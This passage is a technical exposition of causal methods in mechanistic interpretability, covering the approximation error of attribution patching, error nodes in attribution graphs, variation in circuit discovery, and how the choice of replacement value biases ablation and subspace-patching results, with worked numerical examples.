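To use the formula, a researcher must also assume that the cause and the control have no common cause apart from the hidden variable. Two attention heads that read from the same residual stream usually have many other common causes. Dalal and colleagues show that without this assumption, even the direction of the bias is unclear.

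## Attribution scores and the part they leave unexplained

In the earlier two-head example, regressing the output on recordings of head A wrongly attributed a large effect to A. Attribution patching would correctly give A a score of zero, because the gradient is zero when no later component reads A. Attribution scores can still be badly wrong, but for reasons that a bound on confounding doesn't cover.

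### One gradient in place of an experiment

The attribution-patching estimate, ∇M(a) · δ, is exact if the metric M follows a straight line from the original activation *a* to the patched one, *a* + δ. It can fail badly when a component is saturated, meaning that it already pushes so hard that a little more or less makes no difference. Suppose one head's activation is a single number and the logit difference is an S-shaped function of it:

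M(a) = 4 / (1 + e^(−a))

The activation is 4 on the original sentence and −4 on the altered one. Patching lowers the logit difference from 3.93 to 0.07, a fall of 3.86. But the curve is almost flat at 4, with a gradient of 0.071, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.071 × 8 = 0.57. Ranking heads by this score would greatly underrate a head that controls nearly the whole logit difference.

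Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) describe an extreme case in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Researchers sometimes measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the patched model gives the same word probabilities as the normal one and positive otherwise. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

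Curvature can also make a score too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes a case where the effect of a patch levels off as the activation approaches its new value, so the initial slope overstates the full effect. Comparing attribution scores with real patching effects gave an R-squared of 0.27 and a line of best fit with a slope of 0.531. This slope doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. An R-squared of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and two equally spread sets of numbers with that correlation would have a slope of 0.52. The scores were probably about the right size overall, but often large for the wrong parts of the network.

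### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the S-shaped example, the average gradient over five evenly spaced points (−2.4, −0.8, 0.8, 2.4 and 4) is about 0.48. This predicts a fall of 3.83, compared with the true 3.86. With more points, the estimate converges on the true effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.

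Doing this separately for every component is slow. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), scores all edges together. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in *m* steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

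score of edge u → v = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) × Σ ∇_v L(blend k)

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of component *u* on the original and altered prompts, L is the metric with its sign reversed, and ∇_v is the gradient with respect to the input of component *v*. Hanna and colleagues use five steps.

EAP-IG blends the whole input, which changes every activation at once, so its score may not converge to the effect of patching one edge. Suppose the logit difference is the product of two heads' activations, and both activations go from 1 on the original prompt to 0 on the altered one. Patching either head alone lowers the logit difference by 1, which plain attribution patching predicts exactly. In EAP-IG, the gradient for one head equals the other head's activation, which takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 if it changes in proportion to the blend. The predicted fall for each head is the average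 of these values, 0.6, and it approaches 0.5 with more steps because EAP-IG divides the total fall between the two heads.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG and plain attribution patching with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects, higher than that of plain attribution patching on every task. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and the difference between the methods was tiny compared with the errors.

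EAP-IG's advantage was in choosing circuits, which are subsets of edges that are supposed to account for a behaviour. A circuit is faithful if the model behaves the same way when a researcher replaces the activations on all other edges with those from the altered prompt. On a subject-verb agreement task, plain attribution patching gave too little weight to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG found that edge. On indirect object identification, however, circuits based on real patching soon recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when scored by logit difference.

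### Measuring the approximation error

These are all approximation errors, which a researcher can measure by running the patch. The S-shaped example has no hidden variable, so a confounding bound on the error would be zero, but the score is wrong by 3.29.

A limit on curvature is more relevant. *When Attribution Patching Lies* writes the error as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H contains the second derivatives of the metric, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation changes. One extra backward pass gives the first term, so a researcher can add it to the score. The remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how quickly H changes along the path. In the S-shaped example, the correction raises the predicted fall from 0.57 to about 2.7, which is still too small. If the curve were perfectly flat at the starting point, H would also be zero and the correction would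 add nothing.

Nobody knows L₃ exactly for a language model, so the paper estimates it from three points on the path. The resulting bound is not guaranteed to hold. It held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% of those in Gemma-2-2B.

Across 14 combinations of model and task, the paper also found that the average error for the five components with the largest real effects was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. On indirect object identification, one head in GPT-2's layer 4 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. On this task in GPT-2, the correction reduced the average error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. But in Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot on the same task and raised the error from 22% to 47%.

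Averaging over more prompts doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, and that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. They use this regularity to correct the scores by running real patches on a small, representative sample of components on each prompt, then shifting all the untested scores by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest scores.

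For average effects over many prompts, they learned each attention head's typical error from a separate set of prompts. This reduced the error by 75–79% on a task that tests factual knowledge. Economists can rarely do this because they have no sample of cases in which they know the true effect. A researcher using attribution patching can measure the bias in a sample instead of assuming a limit on it.

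### Error nodes as measured omitted variables

A single neuron or head often takes part in many unrelated computations, so some researchers attribute outputs to learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, also using only a few features at a time.

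*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to build attribution graphs. Each graph describes how a model produces its next token on one prompt. The nodes include the active features, the token embeddings and the output logits. The weight of an edge is one node's direct contribution to another.

The features never reproduce an MLP layer's output perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the difference on the prompt under study and add it back to the graph as an error node. Error nodes contribute to later nodes but receive no input themselves, and researchers can't interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position takes from the others, and the denominators that normalisation layers use to rescale the residual stream. The total input to any feature or logit is then a simple sum:

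total input = contributions of features + contributions of embeddings + contributions of error nodes

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that, without error nodes, the edges would sum to the correct total only if the transcoders made no errors.

An error node resembles an omitted variable, since it stands for everything the features miss. In an ordinary regression, the researcher knows neither the omitted variable's values nor its effect on the outcome. In an attribution graph, the researcher can calculate both. Suppose a graph for the sentence about Mary and John has these direct contributions to the logit difference (the numbers are invented):

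| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Features that favour Mary | +6 |
| Features that favour John | −5 |
| Token embeddings | +1 |
| Error nodes that favour Mary | +3 |
| Error nodes that favour John | −1 |
| Logit difference | +4 |

The named features contribute exactly 1 in total. But some of the error could belong to them, for example if the transcoder underestimates how strongly a feature writes to the residual stream. If anything from none to all of each error node's contribution could belong to the named features, the credit they deserve lies in the range

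F − E₋ ≤ credit ≤ F + E₊

where F is their measured contribution, and E₊ and E₋ are the sizes of the positive and negative error contributions. Here the range runs from 1 − 1 = 0 to 1 + 3 = 4, so the named features might deserve credit for none of the logit difference or all of it. Ameisen and colleagues don't calculate such ranges, but they follow from the sum. They require no value for delta or R-max. They do assume that no error node hides large contributions that cancel, such as +10 from a missing feature and −10 from a mistake about a named one.

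This range covers only the final step, but features also receive input from earlier error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores that cover the whole graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of nodes' input that comes from features or embeddings instead of error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. It defines the replacement score as the share of paths from the embeddings to the output that pass only through features. The replacement score is usually lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input at each step came from features, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of two-step paths would avoid error nodes.

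Both scores use the absolute values of contributions, which can make a graph look more complete than it is. In the table, error nodes supply 4 of the 16 units of input in absolute value, so completeness at this node is 75%. But their net contribution is 2, which is half the logit difference.

### Why the range fails in the unfrozen network

The range divides credit for an output that has already occurred. Researchers usually also want to know what would happen if they removed a feature, which would change the parts of the network that were held frozen.

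Normalisation alone can make the range miss the true effect. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, 3 from one feature and 4 from another. A normalisation layer divides both by the stream's length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the logit difference is 5 times the second coordinate after division, or 4. In the frozen graph, the divisor stays at 5, so removing the first feature has no effect. In the real network, removing it shortens the stream to 4, and the logit difference rises to 5 × 4/4 = 5. The graph has no error nodes, so the range is the single value 0, but the true effect is 1.

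Attention causes a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". A feature that responds to "Aunt" could therefore be essential to the prediction and get almost no credit.

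Removing a feature would also change the error nodes. Later MLP layers would receive different inputs and the transcoders would make different errors, but the graph keeps the old ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms are specific to one input, so a model with transcoders and error terms matches the original only on that input.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the same changes in the frozen model and the real one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement). The differences grew considerably over later layers, and they suspect that frozen normalisation explains much of the mismatch in size. The graphs were better at ranking effects, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between their estimates of one feature's influence on another and the measured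 effect of ablating the first feature. Researchers can therefore use a graph to choose which ablations to run, but they still need to run them.

### How large the unexplained part is

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest transcoders had reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model (10 million features) and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (30 million features). These figures measure how much of the MLP layers' output the features miss, which can differ from how much of the behaviour they miss. A small error can matter a great deal if it points in a direction that strongly affects the model's output.

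The graph scores are closer to what a causal claim needs. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but replacement fell to 0.37. Researchers also remove minor nodes to make graphs readable. On another prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, and completeness was 0.70 with the removed nodes counted as errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* calculated both scores for 300 conversations and found that both rose with the number of turns, but didn't establish why.

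For some prompts, the graph explains much less than these scores suggest. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Error nodes also don't show whether a researcher has mislabeled a feature, so a graph without any could still support a false explanation.

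### Variation across inputs and bias

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while most circuit studies average attribution scores over many prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much the results depend on the choice of prompts. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and "Greater-Than", in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than one already given.

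They changed the data in three ways. For bootstrap resampling, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. They also generated fresh datasets and paraphrased the prompts. Each time, they reran the whole circuit search and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

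Méloux and colleagues' overall averages aren't directly comparable, because they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, on which the Llama circuits had very high error. The averages below cover only the five model–task combinations with results for all three kinds of change.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.43 | 0.38 |
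| Fresh datasets | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index averages at least 0.8 under bootstrap resampling. Of the eight combinations they report, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement met this threshold, with an index of 1.00.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, circuit error was 0.66 with bootstrap resampling and 0.15 with fresh datasets. A gap that large suggests that the datasets differed in more than which sentences they included. The index is also sensitive when circuits are small, as many of these were. For example, two six-edge circuits that share four edges have an index of only 0.5.

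The choice of method also affected which edges were found. On Greater-Than, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges, based on the reported index of 0.086, yet their circuit errors were almost identical, at 0.20 and 0.19. A low circuit error is therefore weak evidence that a particular edge is necessary.

Méloux and colleagues also ran the exact intervention on every edge of GPT-2 small. An edge's effect typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Each measurement is exact for its prompt, so this variation reflects real differences in how much the edge matters. With plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They interpret this higher ratio as extra noise from the approximation, but the scores generally had a lower mean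 and a lower standard deviation than the real effects. The ratio rose because the mean fell by more, so much of the apparent instability could be bias.

Using more prompts reduces the uncertainty from variation between prompts but doesn't reduce the bias in attribution scores. Suppose an edge's real effect averages 1.0, while its attribution scores average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the average score is about 0.22 to 0.38. With 10,000 prompts, it narrows to about 0.29 to 0.31 but gets no closer to 1.0. A confidence sequence, which remains valid while a researcher keeps adding prompts, would have the same problem. Running the real patch on a random sample of the prompts would reveal the 0.7 gap between the average score and the average real effect.

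Other variation reflects real differences in what the model does. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that rephrasing prompts changes the circuits researchers find because different templates activate different circuits. This is hard to reconcile with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found between paraphrases, though the two studies may have used very different rewordings. If the explanation is right, averaging scores over templates could produce a circuit that the model doesn't use on any of them, even if every score is exact.

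## Experiments that change one component

Running a real ablation or patch removes the approximation error in an attribution score. It also removes ordinary confounding, so there is no need for methods that bound the effects of unmeasured common causes. The remaining errors come from the intervention itself and from how researchers choose which results to report.

### Why no common cause can distort an ablation

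Suppose the logit difference depends on a head's activation *a* and on one other property of the sentence, W:

Y = βa + γW

In recordings, *a* and W change together from sentence to sentence, which is how W biases a regression. In an ablation, the researcher runs the same sentence twice, once with the head's own activation and once with a replacement value *a′*, and subtracts:

(βa′ + γW) − (βa + γW) = β(a′ − a)

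W is the same in both runs, so it cancels, no matter how large γ is or how closely W determines the head's normal activation. The two runs give both potential outcomes for the same sentence, whereas a randomised trial only makes two groups alike on average. Repeating the runs would give the same numbers.

In the earlier two-head example, a coefficient-stability bound couldn't determine even the sign of head A's effect. No later component reads A's output, so ablating A leaves the logit difference unchanged on every sentence. The researcher learns from this that the effect is zero, without using controls or assuming a value for delta.

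Hidden confounding can't affect a claim that a particular intervention changed a particular output by a given amount, so there is no confounding to bound. A researcher could still calculate a robustness value from ablation results, but it would measure robustness to confounding that can't occur. An average over prompts does have sampling error, which more prompts will reduce.

Ablation also overcomes the lack of overlap in recordings, where a head can't vary once everything upstream of it is fixed. The experimenter creates the missing variation by changing the head's output directly, which often puts the network into a state that no input would produce. Several of the problems below result from this.

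### Ablating the wrong thing

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. The test was a copying task in which the model saw four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the right word fell.

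The code applied the ablation at the wrong step, which is an easy mistake to make. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, 64 per head, and multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes them all. Ablating one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the multiplication. The code zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, which removed a little of every head's output instead of all of one head's.

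The effects from the faulty method had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang found the same pattern in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, with a correlation of 0.001.

The faulty method measured the unconfounded causal effect of a different intervention from the one intended. No sensitivity analysis would have revealed the mistake. Huang found it by auditing the code, and published the corrected version with tests that check whether it zeroes all the requested numbers and no others.

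A poor metric can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small solves none of a set of simple additions, so an ablation can't lower its accuracy on them. It solves 99.5% of the copying problems, and accuracy that high often stays the same while the model becomes much less confident. The average log-probability of the right word in the copying task is −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. An ablation that reduces the log-probability by 0.41 nats lowers this to about 0.29, and the right word may still be the most likely one. Huang therefore compared heads by log-probability.

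### Selecting the heads with the largest effects

Researchers usually ablate every head and report those with the largest estimated effects. Some of these estimates will be large by chance, because a head's effect varies from prompt to prompt. If none of 144 heads had any average effect, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.05 nats, the five largest estimates would still average about 0.11 nats.

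Huang guarded against this by using 100 prompts to select five heads and another 100 to measure their effects. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both sets (rank correlation 0.974), so luck had little effect on which heads were selected.

Huang then compared the five heads with matched controls, which are components that resemble the selected ones but that the researcher has no reason to think are special. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and, for a stricter comparison, another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads, excluding those heads. Each figure below is the average effect of ablating the five heads in a set one at a time.

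| | Average effect on new prompts (nats) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Other heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

No control set matched the selected heads, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 draws. But the selected heads had the five largest effects on the first 100 prompts, so no control set could have beaten them there, and because the ranking was so stable, none was likely to beat them on the second 100. The p-value is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the size of the gap is more informative.

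Huang then tested whether the heads matter for copying in particular by measuring how the same ablations affected addition, an unrelated task. The ablations hurt performance on both tasks. The effect on addition was about two-thirds as large as the effect on copying, a difference of 0.139 nats. Compared with ablating random heads, that difference had a p-value of 0.078. In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats, with a p-value of 0.001.

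In GPT-2 small, these five heads clearly affect copying, but they may affect almost everything else too. Four of them are in the first two layers, and every later layer can use their output. Arithmetic is also a poor comparison task, because a model that never gets the answer right may have no working computation for a head to contribute to. A better control would be heads selected in the same way for a different task that the model can do.

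Comparison with a control can considerably reduce the effect attributed to a component. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units that responded most to particular grammatical rules and replaced their activations with averages. This lowered performance on new sentences by 7.88% on average, but replacing random units lowered it by 5.82%.

### What to put in the component's place

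An ablation must replace the component's output with some value, and a transformer has no value that means "absent". *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

Suppose a head outputs 3 on half of all sentences and 5 on the other half, and the logit difference equals its output. The table compares the average squared change in the logit difference.

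| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | (3² + 5²) / 2 = 17 |
| The head's output on a random sentence | (0² + 2²) / 2 = 2 |
| The average, 4 | (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1 |

Most of the effect of zero ablation here comes from removing a constant that carries no information about the sentence. If the head's average output were zero, zero and mean ablation would be identical. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found this pattern across seven real models. In five of them, average activations were close to zero, and the performance drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, so the choice between zero and mean ablation matters more there than it might elsewhere.

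The gap between replacement methods can be wider when a researcher keeps a proposed circuit and replaces everything outside it. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were activations from other inputs. Zeros gave the higher score partly because they also removed components that push against the correct answer.

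A replacement value can also make the network do something it never normally does. Suppose the example above also has a later neuron that is inactive whenever the head's output is above 2 and lowers the logit difference by 6 when the output is 0. This neuron never fires on real sentences. Zero ablation now lowers the average logit difference by 10 instead of 4, and the extra 6 comes from a pathway that has no role in the model's ordinary behaviour.

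*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create unnatural states even when every replacement value is natural. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). If a researcher combines the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. The paper proves that this can happen for any region except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. In tests of three common methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

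Grant and colleagues don't conclude that all such interventions are invalid. The unnatural part of an activation doesn't undermine a claim about the output if later layers ignore it. It becomes a problem when it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues use constructed networks to show that the output can then exactly match the researcher's prediction.

Mechanistic Validity's *Woodward Interventionism*, a project page about what makes an ablation valid, says that unnatural activations may introduce confounders. That label is misleading because the unnatural value affects the output only through the component the researcher changed, so there is no common cause and a confounding bound wouldn't detect the problem. The page's suggestion to add noise of increasing size to a component and check whether the damage grows smoothly is more useful. A sudden jump could mean that the larger changes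 have switched something on.

### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a replacement value that does as little harm as possible. It distinguishes two ways an ablation can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, for example by making the model treat one sentence as another or by giving later layers a combination that did not occur in training. A researcher measuring how much a component matters is interested in deletion.

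Their method replaces the component's output with a single constant, the same for every input, chosen to minimise the average loss. The loss here is the difference between the predictions of the ablated model and those of the full one. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs *a*. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of *a* that makes g(a) smallest

No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss. If the replacement is random, as in resample ablation, its expected loss is an average of g(a) over the possible values of a, which can't be lower than the smallest g(a). Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete all the information the component carried about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

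They compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They also replaced each component's activation with its activation on a matching sentence that has different names. They consider this the best of the earlier methods when a suitable sentence exists.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with patching from a matching sentence |
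|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, a better replacement value would have avoided about nine-tenths of the loss from zero ablation and two-thirds of the loss from mean ablation. So the size of an ablation effect in GPT-2 small can depend more on the replacement value than on the information in the component.

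A small optimal loss doesn't prove that a component does nothing, because the constant can supply whatever is the same across all the prompts. If a head only signaled that a name comes next, the same signal would be right for every sentence in this task, and optimal ablation would give the head a loss of about zero. Testing it on varied text could give a very different result. Li and Janson also find the constant by gradient descent, so the loss they report may be somewhat above the true minimum.

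Li and Janson also applied the idea to factual recall. The earlier method adds random noise to the name of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores one group of layers and measures how much of the probability of the right answer returns. Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6%, whereas with noise no group of five attention layers at that position recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant seems to show more sharply where the model recalls the fact, though some of the higher peak could arise because they trained it to make the restored probability as high as possible.

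### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

Training an intervention to produce an effect is a more serious problem when a researcher patches only part of a component. Many researchers think networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so they patch the activation along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn such a direction, usually by rewarding patches that make the model behave as if the concept had changed.

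Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can succeed with a direction that the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Like head A, the first unit responds to the input, but no later component uses its output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal from input to output. We then patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along various directions.

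| What the patch changes | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first and second units, completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) makes the network behave exactly as if its input were 5. The two runs differ in the first unit, and the direction weights the first and second units equally, so the patch adds half of that difference to each. The second unit then changes the output through a connection that is inactive on every real input. Copying both units completely has no effect, because the second unit is zero in both runs.

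Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. When the model identifies the indirect object, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names came first, and heads in later layers use that signal. Earlier research had found that the MLP layer in between contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that MLP layer to carry the signal, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that the later computation can't read. For the residual stream, this was the part that the three most important downstream heads can't read.

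| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The percentages show how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, where 100% would leave the model undecided on average. In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears without the unread part, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion. They acknowledge that the layer might contain two signals that cancel, but consider this unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

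Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They argue that natural activations usually vary in ways that don't affect the next layer, so a good direction may have a large component that has no effect there. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal, and calculate that the unit keeps only 20% of its effect, with an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

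That calculation is flawed because Wu and colleagues patch with a vector that is too short. Removing the unread part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they don't restore its length to 1. They claim in a footnote that restoring the length would make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss, because the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The direction (1, 1, 0) gives the same result, because its readable part lies along the same line. The small network therefore shows that the test can fail to separate a good direction from a bad one, although not in the way Wu and colleagues describe. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs instead of one, so different directions can have different readable parts and the test can be informative.

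Wu and colleagues' objection to the size of the effect is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch could lower a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 and score about 50% on the logit measure without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently supplies half the required shift is important. Wu and colleagues' own experiments gave similar figures, 4% and 70%, so the dispute is about interpretation. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, because it trains each direction on a single pair of facts and never tests it on others.

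Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to tell how much of such an effect comes from the training. They compare patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular pieces and each is patched separately, the effects sum to that of patching the whole activation, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. In the three-unit network, which is exactly linear, the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have effects of +4, −4 and +4, and the whole activation has an effect of +4. One piece can have a larger effect than the whole activation only when the other pieces have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

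A training objective that rewards larger effects favors such parts. In the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction for the sentiment of a film review had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of maximizing the effect. Across 14 models, this brought the effect just before the output close to that target.

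This is another form of selecting the best-looking component, but from all possible directions instead of 144 heads. Testing on new prompts doesn't correct it. Makelov and colleagues and Tanyel and Ayvaz both measured effects on examples they hadn't used for training, and the excess remained. A researcher who reports a learned direction's effect should therefore report the whole activation's effect next to it. For the MLP layer in GPT-2 small, these would be 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the whole activation, which readers would probably not accept as evidence that the layer carries the signal.

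### A range across replacement values

The uncertainty about the replacement value is the easiest of these problems to bound, because a researcher can simply try several. None of these papers combines such a range with matched controls for each replacement, but the calculation is short. For each replacement rule *r*, take

excess(r) = effect of the component under *r* − effect of matched controls under *r*

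and report the smallest and largest excess. The numbers here are invented.

| Replacement | Selected head | Average of matched controls | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Random input | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The head's raw effect varies threefold, from 0.30 to 0.90, but its excess over the controls varies only from 0.25 to 0.40. Much of the variation in the raw effect came from damage that ablating any head would have caused. The selected head and the controls have to be ablated by the same rule. Comparing the selected head under optimal ablation with the controls under zero ablation would wrongly suggest that it matters less than they do.

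The researcher should choose the replacement rules before seeing the results and be able to defend each one. The mean, a random input and the optimal constant are reasonable defaults, and zero is defensible if the component's output is often near zero. When the effect is a loss, Li and Janson's proof implies that no replacement independent of the input can give the component a smaller loss than the optimal constant does. The proof sets no lower limit on the component's excess over the controls, because optimal ablation also lowers the controls' loss. The component's own loss has no comparable upper limit, since a sufficiently extreme replacement value can do almost unlimited damage. The controls should match the selected component in layer and typical output size, and all effects should be measured on prompts that were not used in the selection.

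*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered performance by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, so the excess for the selected heads is about 35%. The paper doesn't report mean ablation of random heads, but if the damage were similar, the excess would be about 30%. Both figures are far too large for the choice of replacement value to explain.

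Such a range covers only the values the researcher tried, so it isn't a confidence interval, and it leaves out sampling error across prompts. It would look just as narrow if the code ablated the wrong numbers, as in Huang's audit. All the replacements might activate the same dormant pathway, or later components might compensate for the missing head under every rule and make each effect too small. The range also applies only to the prompts in the experiment. Even on those prompts, a head with a large excess may carry the position of a name instead of the name itself, and trying more replacement values wouldn't show which.

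## Experiments that change many components at once

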